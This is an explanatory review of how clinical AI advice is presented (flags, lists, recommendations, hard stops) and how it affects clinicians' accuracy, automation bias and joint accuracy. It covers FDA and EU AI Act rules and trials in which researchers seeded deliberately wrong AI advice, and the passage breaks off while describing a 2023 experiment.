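# Suggestions or directives in clinical AI: automation bias and the joint accuracy of clinicians and AI

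## What suggestion, directive and automation bias mean

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's data to help a clinician make a decision about care, for example by giving a risk score, a warning or a proposed treatment. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades, such as alerts for bad interactions between prescribed drugs. Newer systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past cases instead of people writing them, and often nobody can fully read those rules. Makers, regulators and medical associations usually present the output as a suggestion, which the clinician may refuse. The hope is that clinicians who are free to refuse will notice when the software is wrong, so that clinician and software together make better decisions than they would if the software named the action to take. Only experiments can show whether this is true, and those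 experiments first require a settled meaning of "suggestion".

### One decision, five forms of advice

A 68-year-old woman comes into hospital with pneumonia and develops sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Her blood pressure is falling. Fluid through a drip may raise it, but she also has a weak heart, and too much fluid may end up in her lungs. The doctor could instead start a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. Suppose an AI system analyses her record and ranks half a litre of fluid, followed by a reassessment, above both two litres of fluid and the vasopressor. The designers of the screen can present that result in at least five ways.

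| Form of advice | What the doctor sees | What it takes to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive flag | "High risk of septic shock" | Nothing, since the flag names no action |
| List of options | "500 ml of fluid; 2 litres of fluid; vasopressor" | Picking another item, or none |
| Single recommendation | "Consider 500 ml of fluid, then reassess" | Ordering something else |
| Instruction | "Give 500 ml of fluid now" | Ordering something else against an explicit command |
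| Hard stop | The computer blocks her order for 2 litres | Finding someone who can lift the block |

"Advice" is the general word for all five. The flag and the list are suggestions because they leave the choice of action open, as would a message inviting the doctor to review the patient's fluid balance. The other forms are directives because they name the action to take or, in the case of the hard stop, block the alternative. A single recommendation such as "Consider 500 ml" counts as the mildest kind of directive because it gives the doctor one action to accept or reject, though many makers would call it a suggestion because it is worded politely. A soft stop is a less restrictive version of the hard stop, an alert that interrupts an order but lets the doctor override it.

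The word "directive" combines several features that designers can vary separately. The most obvious is content, since the flag describes the patient and everything below it in the table concerns what to do. Another is the number of options, though a ranked list blurs this because a hurried doctor may treat the top item as the recommendation. Wording ("consider", "give") can change while content and number stay fixed. Timing can also vary, so the same half-litre recommendation might appear before the doctor has formed a view, or only after she has typed an order of her own. The last feature is the effort needed to refuse, which may be nothing, a click, a typed reason or a phone call to the pharmacy. This effort need not match the wording. A recommendation that says "consider" is still easier to accept than to refuse if the order form below it already has 500 ml filled in.

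Readers need these distinctions to interpret the experiments. If doctors who see a flag make fewer mistakes than doctors who see an instruction, the cause could be the content, the number of options or the wording. The flag might also have omitted the system's ranking of treatments, leaving doctors with less information that could mislead them. An experiment on sepsis treatment offers evidence about the number of options, and a trial of a hard stop offers evidence about how hard it is to refuse. A comparison that changes several features at once can't show which one caused the difference.

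### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and especially from aviation. Psychologists such as Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka popularized it in the 1990s, when cockpits were becoming more automated and researchers wanted to know whether crews still checked their other instruments. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the phenomenon is comparatively old, and it now occurs in medicine too.

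Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice. For example, the system has the woman's weight wrong and recommends two litres, and the doctor gives them. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because nothing prompted her to. For example, the system misses early sepsis in a second patient on the ward, and a doctor who would once have noticed the rising pulse does not look because no alarm has sounded. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses the same two errors in its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and defines automation bias as the propensity to over-rely on "a suggestion from an automated system". That definition includes over-reliance on mildly worded advice. Softer wording would not help the second patient, because the system gave the doctor no advice.

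Two further terms describe how clinicians respond to advice, whatever the cause. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. An example of under-reliance is a doctor who gives two litres of fluid when the system correctly ranks half a litre first, which can harm the patient's lungs.

Over-reliance and automation bias overlap but are not the same. A doctor who checks the record carefully, finds a wrong recommendation plausible and follows it has over-relied on the AI, but she has not skipped the checking. She may also follow wrong advice that matches the mistake she would have made on her own. An experimenter who counts wrong answers after wrong advice therefore needs a comparison with unaided clinicians, who decide the same cases without AI advice. Because a change that reduces one kind of error may increase the other, counting only one kind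 doesn't show which form of advice is better. That comparison requires joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct when a clinician decides with AI advice. If joint accuracy exceeds the accuracy of both the unaided clinician and the AI alone, the pair shows complementarity, which is what people usually mean when they say that doctor and machine are better together.

### Augmenting clinicians without replacing them

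The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", to stress that the software is there to assist. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) describes a similar World Health Organization principle that AI systems must preserve clinicians' capacity for independent judgment, and that "the final decision should remain with humans". Gitau, who develops software that classifies plasma cells in bone marrow to help diagnose the blood cancer multiple myeloma, endorses the principle as an ethical commitment. On this view, the clinical expert should have both the authority to decide and the accountability for the decision.

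People defend this arrangement on several grounds, only one of which is accuracy. The accuracy argument is that clinicians can add what they know from outside the record to the software's output, and can catch the output when it is wrong. For example, the woman with sepsis may have told a nurse that she has been vomiting since yesterday, which makes her more dehydrated than her chart suggests. FDA describes permissible decision support in these terms, as something that professionals incorporate into a decision along with other factors they are aware of.

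Gitau accepts the principle but doubts that it works by itself. Pathologists are short of time, marrow smears are demanding to read, and software that has passed validation and approval seems authoritative. Automation bias is most dangerous under these conditions. Over time, as the software takes over routine smears, pathologists also see fewer of them and may lose the fluency they need to recognise a wrong output. Gitau proposes showing confidence levels with each output, requiring clinicians to confirm a recommendation explicitly before it enters the record, and making disagreement easy. Gitau presents no original data but identifies the weak point in the accuracy claim, which is that the freedom to refuse improves decisions only if clinicians use it in the right cases.

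A different argument is about whose values a decision reflects. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) separates three senses in which a person can be responsible for a decision. Accountability is about who deserves blame or praise, and answerability is about who can explain and justify the decision. A decision is attributable to a person when it reflects their aims and priorities, as a lenient sentence reflects a judge's leniency. Most writing on AI and responsibility is about accountability, but Zeiser thinks that decision support threatens attributability more.

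This is because a system that recommends a treatment must assume an aim, a set of acceptable means and some way of weighing benefits against side effects. Whether half a litre is best for the woman with the weak heart depends on how bad a spell on a ventilator would be compared with another hour of low blood pressure. The doctor may have no way to see how the system weighed the two. One of Zeiser's examples is a neural network that predicts which therapy physicians would choose for a breast cancer patient. Its recommendations sum up what other doctors thought right in past cases without showing why. A doctor who follows such a recommendation without understanding and endorsing the values behind it makes a decision that is less her own, which Zeiser calls an attributability gap. The gap can arise even when the system has every fact right, because the system may weigh those facts differently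 from the doctor, and it remains even if their values happen to match.

Zeiser considers three ways of closing it. Designers could make the system's values visible, so that clinicians can endorse or reject them. Current explanation tools do this only partly. A heat map on a scan shows which areas influenced the model's output, but not whether they should have. Designers could instead let clinicians adjust the values, which might also help patients get treatment that fits their priorities. Or they could limit the software to description. For example, a program could classify a mole as potentially cancerous and leave people to decide whether to remove it, monitor it or do nothing.

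This last proposal is the principled case for the descriptive flag, but Zeiser qualifies it, because descriptions carry values too. Developers chose what the model should detect, which patients' data to train it on and whether its output should meet a fairness standard. In the sepsis case, somebody also set the level of risk at which the flag appears, and so decided how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one patient. Clinicians have always taken findings on trust from scientists whose methods they could not inspect. Zeiser accepts that this is unavoidable but argues that machine learning makes the problem worse, because many choices in building a model rest on the developers' intuition and never appear in a textbook. The conclusion is that attributability comes in degrees. Description preserves more of it than recommendation does, and how much that matters depends on the decision.

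The argument supports lists less than it supports flags. Whoever compiles a list of fluids and drugs has already judged which treatments are acceptable, and whoever ranks the list has weighed them against each other. Although a list is a suggestion in ordinary speech, it is a good way towards prescription in Zeiser's terms. People who favour suggestions may therefore want quite different things on the screen, depending on whether their reason is ownership or choice.

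Gitau names three parties who might be responsible when an AI-assisted diagnosis harms a patient: the clinician who did not scrutinise the output, the developer who released an overconfident model, and the institution that installed it without safeguards. Who is responsible remains unsettled in both law and philosophy. Calling the output a suggestion at least gives the developer an argument that the clinician made the decision, which would be a motive for using the label whatever its effect on patients.

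If a good trial found that doctors order the right fluids more often when given an instruction than when shown a flag, it would be evidence against the claim that suggestions lead to more accurate decisions. It would not weaken Zeiser's argument, which never relied on suggestions producing fewer errors. A hospital might still accept some loss of accuracy to keep decisions with its doctors, but it could not then reasonably tell patients that suggestions are safer. Similarly, a trial that favoured suggestions would not show whether the doctors had understood or endorsed the values built into those suggestions.

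### The FDA on lists and single recommendations

American law builds the preference for suggestions into the boundary between regulated and unregulated software. With the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software inside the definition may need clearance or approval from FDA before sale; software outside it does not. The guidance in force dates from 29 January 2026 and replaces a version issued earlier that month, which had itself replaced one of 2022. It does not bind anyone, but it tells makers how the agency intends to act. Software falls outside the definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

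1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as practice guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on them.

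The number of recommendations matters under Criterion 3. FDA accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, if the maker does not intend it to replace or direct the professional's judgment. Software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" fails the criterion. Such software is not banned, but its maker faces device regulation that the maker of a list avoids, which is a considerable incentive to produce lists.

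The 2026 revision weakened that incentive. FDA now intends not to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the change followed complaints that developers had to build artificial choice into tools even where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best path. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, cautions that FDA still interprets the statute to mean that a single recommendation fails the criteria, though it does not intend to enforce that interpretation in these cases. It adds that FDA has not defined how a developer should establish that one recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

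In FDA's examples, a program may name one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, or assign a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care. FDA's tolerance does not cover urgent cases, such as acute back pain after an injury or a prediction that a patient will have a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

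The woman with sepsis would encounter software on both sides of this boundary. FDA does not regulate a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and offers several options for intravenous fluids. It does regulate, as a device, a program that detects sepsis from the record and sounds an alarm, because it considers the alarm a specific diagnostic output or directive that supports a time-critical decision. Yet the alarm is a descriptive flag, since it names no treatment. FDA's unregulated examples also include an alert that tells a professional a test order is redundant and advises her to cancel it, although this alert names a single action. FDA evidently sorts software by how specific and urgent its output is, so its categories cannot be read as a ruling that descriptions are safer than recommendations.

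Presenting a list of options is not enough by itself to keep software outside FDA's definition of a device. Under Criterion 4, FDA also recommends that makers disclose the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and show the professional what is known and missing for the individual patient. Two of FDA's examples differ mainly in how much they disclose. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient can fall outside the definition if it supplies full reports of the underlying clinical studies and identifies those that best match the patient. FDA regards a program that ranks depression treatments from a similar database as a device because it provides neither the full reports nor the matching.

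FDA also discusses automation bias under Criterion 4. It argues that the bias increases in urgent situations, because the user lacks the time to consider other information, and concludes that software for time-critical decisions does not allow independent review. Its only source for this passage is a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support, published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The 2022 version raised the concern under Criterion 3, which distinguishes lists from directives. According to Crowell's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, the agency then treated high automation and time pressure as signs that software would replace the professional's judgment, possibly making the professional more prone to automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) records the move to Criterion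 4. FDA now uses automation bias to argue against rushed decisions and advice that nobody can examine, but it cites no evidence that clinicians over-rely less on a list than on a single recommendation.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bases its duties on a system's risk class, not on the form of its advice. *Article 14*, the rule on human oversight in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the systems' capacities and limitations and interpret their output correctly. Under paragraph 4(b), overseers must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically, which the Act calls "automation bias". Under paragraph 4(d), they must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. A hard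 stop that nobody in the hospital could lift would be difficult to reconcile with that last requirement.

Paragraph 4(b) applies "in particular" to systems that provide "information or recommendations" for human decisions. Its warning therefore covers both a descriptive flag and a recommended treatment, whereas the FDA guidance treats the two differently. The paragraph requires only awareness of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their bodies or faces, Article 14 also forbids action until two competent people have separately verified the match, with exceptions for police and border work. It has no such rule for medicine.

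Laux and Ruschemeier find the mention of automation bias odd for a statute. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, and the legislative history does not explain why. They also argue that the causes of the bias do not match how the Act divides responsibility between the provider, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it. For example, the provider can design a clear screen with a warning on it, but the hospital that uses the system decides how many patients each doctor has to see in an hour.

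None of this binds the makers of medical devices yet. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 113, which gives AI systems in products already covered by EU safety legislation until 2 August 2028 to comply. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists medical devices among these products and gives the previous deadline as 2 August 2027.

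The substance of the duty may change before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the political agreement behind the amendments kept AI-enabled medical devices in the high-risk regime. But a new paragraph in Article 2 lets the Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15, including the article on oversight, apply where device law already gives equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers. A separate proposal to revise the device regulations would go further. Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026) said in January that it would move medical devices to a part of the Act under which manufacturers have only token obligations, which do not include Article 14.

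## When softer advice raises or lowers joint accuracy

Regulators can require that clinicians stay free to refuse advice. Whether that freedom makes decisions more accurate depends on how often the AI is right, and on what clinicians do when it is right and when it is wrong. A short formula connects these quantities. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its advice is right. Let *c* be the share of final decisions that are correct when the advice is right, and *w* the share that are correct when the advice is wrong. Joint accuracy, *T*, is then:

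*T* = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*w*

Under-reliance lowers *c*, and over-reliance lowers *w*. A doctor who always followed the AI would have a *c* of 1 and a *w* of 0, so her accuracy would equal the AI's.

### The break-even point

Softer advice leaves more of the choice open than a directive does, or is easier to refuse. It usually raises *w* and lowers *c*, since clinicians who feel freer to refuse will refuse some right advice along with the wrong. *Beyond Recommender*, an experiment with different roles for an AI, found this kind of trade. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) reports that an AI that recommended an answer outright reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance, while one cast as a devil's advocate did the opposite. Softer advice therefore gives higher joint accuracy only if:

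(1 − *a*) × gain in *w* > *a* × loss in *c*

In an invented example, doctors decide whether or not to give a patient with sepsis more fluid now. With a directive, they decide correctly in 92% of cases when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong. With a softer form of the same advice, the figures are 86% and 55%. The softer form therefore raises *w* by 0.15 and lowers *c* by 0.06, and the two forms tie when *a* = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.06), or about 71%. Suppose the AI's accuracy changes but doctors respond to right and wrong advice in the same way. If the AI is right 60% of the time, joint accuracy is 73.6% with the softer form and 71.2% with the directive. If the AI is right 90% of the time, joint accuracy is 82.9% with the softer form and 86.8% with the directive.

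This matters for reading experiments, because researchers often show participants far more wrong advice than the system would normally give. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a model that was 86% accurate. To see how people handled errors, they selected each participant's 16 reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them. That is a sensible way to measure *w*, but it gives the overall accuracy of people working with an AI that is right only 50% of the time. In the sepsis example, the softer form would give higher joint accuracy than the directive if the AI were 50% accurate (70.5% against 66.0%), but lower if it were 86% accurate (81.7% against 84.7%).

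Readers can correct for this by putting a realistic *a* into the formula, but the correction is only approximate because people adjust to the quality of the advice they get. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which people quickly over-relied on highly reliable automation and under-relied on unreliable automation. Doctors who see an error in every second case may become more suspicious than they would be on a ward, which would raise *w* and lower *c*.

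### Following less and judging better

Suppose an AI is right in seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a doctor follows seven of its ten recommendations. Schoeffer and colleagues show that her accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven she follows. She gets all ten decisions right if she rejects the three wrong recommendations, but only four if she rejects three right ones.

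A doctor who cannot tell right advice from wrong follows both at the same rate, *A*. For decisions with two options, Schoeffer and colleagues derive her expected accuracy as:

(1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)·*A*

Suppose a clinician is choosing between two options and rejects the AI's advice at random. If the AI is right 70% of the time, she is right 70% of the time when she follows all of its advice, 58% when she follows 70% of it and 50% when she follows half. Because she is equally likely to reject right and wrong recommendations, *c* (the share of right recommendations she follows) falls by as much as *w* (the share of wrong ones she rejects) rises. Wording that makes her more reluctant without helping her tell right advice from wrong will therefore lower joint accuracy as long as the AI is right more than half the time.

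The doctors in the sepsis example are better than that. They follow 92% of right directives and 60% of wrong ones, and the softer form reduces these figures to 86% and 45%. One measure of their judgment is an odds ratio, the odds that they follow right advice divided by the odds that they follow wrong advice. This ratio is about 7.7 with the directive and 7.5 with the softer form. So the softer form has made them stricter about which advice they follow, without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. Strictness helps when the AI is poor because the advice they already doubted was more often wrong.

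A form of advice that improved clinicians' judgment could raise both figures, for example to 94% and 55%. It would then beat the directive at every level of AI accuracy. If suggestions did this, the case for them would be much stronger, because hospitals could adopt them without first measuring how accurate the AI was.

Two experiments outside medicine show that following less advice doesn't necessarily mean judging it better. In a study by Schoeffer and colleagues on the fairness of AI-assisted decisions, the AI was right 57.1% of the time. Explanations that highlighted gendered features lowered the share of advice that participants followed from 59.6% to 56.5%, which is closer to the AI's accuracy, but joint accuracy also fell, from 59.5% to 58.0%. These figures imply that *w*, the share of wrong advice rejected, rose by about two percentage points, while *c*, the share of right advice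 followed, fell by about four. In a study by Liu and colleagues, participants with a 67% accurate AI followed about 85% of its right advice and 87% of its wrong advice, so they were no more likely to reject advice when it was wrong.

Designers have mostly tried to improve judgment by adding explanations, such as heat maps or highlighted words. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes that such explanations rarely help people to rely on AI appropriately or to outperform it. A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that explanations increased appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that explanations helped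 people to recognise errors.

How well anyone can judge when to reject the AI's advice also depends on the kind of errors it makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a person could detect, from systematic ones. If all errors were random, the most accurate policy would be to follow the AI always or never, depending on whether it was more accurate than the clinician on average. Freedom to refuse is useful when clinicians can detect errors, such as when they can see that the patient's recorded weight is wrong.

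### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The figures *c* and *w* don't separate what clinicians already knew from what the advice did to them. A doctor who follows right advice may have been about to do the same thing anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, and calculate two measures from the cases in which the person and the AI disagree:

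- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the final decision was right ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong.

Both measures run from 0 to 1. A person who scores 1 on both always adopts the AI's answer when it is better than their own and never when it is worse.

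The sepsis example, again with invented numbers, illustrates the calculation. In 100 cases where the AI is right, the doctors' first decision is right in 80. With the directive, they change their minds in 12 of the 20 cases they first got wrong, so relative AI reliance is 0.60 and they end with 92 correct decisions. With the softer form, they change their minds in only 6, which gives 0.30 and 86 correct decisions. In another 100 cases, the AI is wrong and the doctors are first right in 60. They keep 40 of these right decisions with the directive and 55 with the softer form, so relative self-reliance rises from 0.67 to 0.92.

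Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI. Under their definition, which is narrower than usual, a doctor over-relies only if she had the right answer and abandoned it for the AI's wrong one. A doctor who was already going to make the same mistake as the AI is not counted in either measure. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out the competing classifications, and under the traditional one she is over-reliant. Two experiments that use different definitions can therefore report different rates of over-reliance from identical behaviour.

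The measures also require clinicians to make a first decision before they see the advice, which many never do in practice because the advice is already on the screen. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may anchor on their first answer, so recording it can change the reliance that the researcher wants to measure.

### The ceiling on complementarity

Someone who always picked a correct answer when either the doctor's unaided answer or the AI's was correct would be wrong only when both were wrong. The highest joint accuracy possible from choosing between the two answers is therefore 1 minus the probability that both are wrong.

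The highest joint accuracy a doctor and an AI can reach depends on how accurate each is and how often both are wrong on the same cases. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and the doctor in 80%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of cases, so the ceiling on their joint accuracy is 98%. But the same patients may be difficult for both, or the AI may have learned from the records of doctors with similar habits. If both are wrong in 8% of cases, the ceiling falls to 92%, only two points above the AI alone, even though each is as accurate as before. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between how often both are wrong and how often chance would predict it the excess joint error. Here it is 8% − 2% = 6 percentage points.

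Shi and colleagues measured the overlap between human and AI errors on 3,957 nonclinical questions, such as whether an AI's answer was deceptive or its plan unsafe. Majority answers from groups of three online raters were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI was right 65.3% of the time. A referee who always picked the correct answer when the raters or the AI had given it would have reached 78.0%, compared with 87% if their errors had been independent. When raters saw the AI's three best candidate answers, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions the AI got right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions it got wrong. Their overall accuracy changed little, to 61.7%. The assisted raters were less useful as a check on the AI, because the same referee could now reach only about 72%. Shi and colleagues cannot show that the assistance caused these changes, since they have no record of random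 assignment to the conditions.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that the more a person's information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI capability in which the pair can outperform either alone. When the overlap is large, a weak AI does more harm than good because the person misuses it, and a strong AI does better without the person.

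The sepsis doctors' results can be compared with the best they could have achieved. Their first decisions, which also measure their unaided accuracy, were right in 80% of the cases the AI got right and 60% of the cases it got wrong.

| AI alone | Unaided doctors | With directive | With softer form | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0% | 72.0% | 71.2% | 73.6% | 84.0% |
| 71.4% | 74.3% | 77.1% | 77.1% | 88.6% |
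| 90.0% | 78.0% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 96.0% |

When the AI is 60% accurate, the directive makes the doctors slightly less accurate than they are unaided, and only the softer form makes the doctors and AI more accurate together than either is alone. When the AI is 90% accurate, both forms help the doctors but leave them less accurate than the AI. One form of advice can therefore be clearly better than the other and still leave the doctors less accurate than one party working alone.

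Small experiments can also produce complementarity by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right in seven of ten decisions and a person follows seven of its recommendations at random, the person has an 18.3% chance of beating the AI. With 100 decisions, an AI that is 60% accurate and a person who follows 95% of its recommendations at random, the chance is still about 31%. Both figures are for beating the AI alone, so the chance of beating both the AI and the unaided clinician may be lower.

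### What the formula leaves out

This analysis treats each decision as right or wrong, but many clinical decisions are matters of degree. If half a litre of fluid is best, 600 ml is a smaller mistake than two litres, yet the formula would count both as wrong or need an arbitrary cut-off between them. Clinicians can also adopt part of the advice by moving their planned dose towards the recommended one, as researchers have observed in sepsis treatment. Counting acceptances and refusals misses this. The ceiling applies only to a choice between two existing answers, but a doctor who re-examines the patient after a warning may find a better treatment than either she or the AI first proposed.

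Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose a mistake made after wrong advice does four times as much harm as one made after right advice. The gain in *w* then counts four times, and the break-even point in the sepsis example rises from 71% to 91%, so softer advice would be safer even with a very good AI. If the harms are reversed, the break-even point falls to 38%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) accounts for such differences by scoring decisions by their expected payoff instead of counting how many are correct. Someone still has to set the payoffs, and doctors and patients may disagree about them.

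Finally, *c* and *w* may change as clinicians gain experience. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 online participants used an AI to help them distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever. They became better at knowing when to rely on a model trained on balanced data, but a model trained on too many dengue cases disrupted that ability. *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023) also found a relationship between learning and appropriate reliance, in an experiment with 100 participants. But if pathologists lose fluency as software takes over their routine smears, as Gitau fears, fewer of their first answers will be right, and *w* will fall however softly the advice is worded.

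## Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice

The case for suggestions depends on *w*, the share of decisions that clinicians get right when the AI is wrong. Waiting for a working system to make mistakes would be slow, so researchers usually write the mistakes themselves. They give clinicians vignettes (written or simulated cases) with advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how often the clinicians follow it. These experiments measure the harm that softer forms of advice are supposed to limit.

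### A trial in which doctors could ignore the AI

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, which NEJM AI published in 2026. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT. They had learned what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose the patients in six vignettes, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians could consult the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

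The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), explains the scoring. For each patient, the physicians named three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three graders marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group chose the right diagnosis as most likely in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

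These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the errors affected only the three vignettes that contained them, the loss on those vignettes was twice the average, or 28 points on the reasoning score and about 37 on the choice of diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who saw an error was probably larger still.

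Physicians in Qazi's trial could choose whether to open the AI's recommendations and whether to accept them, so they had more freedom than a doctor who is shown a recommendation automatically. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had suggested in *Do as AI say* that giving AI advice only on request might reduce over-reliance. In Qazi's trial, optional advice still misled physicians whose training had prepared them for errors, so the two measures together were not enough. The trial cannot show whether either measure helped, because no group saw the advice automatically and no group went without training. Advice alone was also not enough in a later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, where adding warnings raised scores by 7.6 points.

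### Automation bias or the ordinary effect of wrong information

Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, and in their registration they treat a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger bias. Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object that the loss is the ordinary effect of wrong information. A mistaken laboratory report or a senior colleague's wrong opinion would also lower a doctor's score, but nobody would call that effect automation bias.

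The objection is fair, given the trial's design. Both groups received AI advice, so the trial compares good AI advice with bad and doesn't test whether bad advice does more damage when it comes from a machine than from a person. It therefore shows over-reliance, but not that the physicians skipped their own checking, which automation bias implies.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to give further groups the same recommendations, right and wrong, under the name of a human colleague. They could then compare how much physicians' accuracy drops between right and wrong advice when the source is an AI and when it is a person. Automation bias would appear as a larger drop with the AI. An unaided group would show how many physicians would have made the mistake anyway, and even a small trial can easily include one. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence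 on Differential Diagnoses*, researchers in Japan randomly assigned 22 physicians to work with or without an AI's list of ten diagnoses, which lacked the right one in half of the 16 vignettes.

Gaube and colleagues had already varied the stated source of the advice. They showed eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and a proposed diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had prepared all the advice, which was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some participants read that it came from an AI system, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists did 40.1% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did 37.5% better. The stated source made no statistically significant difference to accuracy in either group, although radiologists rated the advice lower when they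 thought it came from an AI.

That result favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but not decisively. Each participant saw only two wrong diagnoses, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference between the labels. A brief diagnosis attached to an X-ray may also persuade people less than several fluent paragraphs from a language model.

An eye-tracking study provides more direct evidence about checking. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also fixed their eyes on these images less often and for shorter periods. This means they were checking less, though a colleague's reassurance might have had the same effect. The missed cancers are errors of omission, which softer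 wording does not address.

Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), which includes Qazi's trial, calls a claim "demonstrated" only if a study with an appropriate comparator supports it. Claims from trials that lacked the necessary comparator are called a "signal". Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not yet establish how large or lasting the harm is.

How best to reduce these errors depends on why doctors follow wrong AI advice. If they trust an AI no more than a colleague, teaching them about the particular failings of AI addresses the wrong cause. It would make more sense to help them test advice from any source, for example by forming their own opinion first.

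### Biased predictions and misleading mammogram categories

In 2023, two experiments measured how much accuracy clinicians lost when AI advice was wrong, one in hospital medicine and one in breast screening. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians in the United States on vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was to be the cause. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, they first assessed two vignettes without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73%, and then six with an AI model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had systematically biased the model, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

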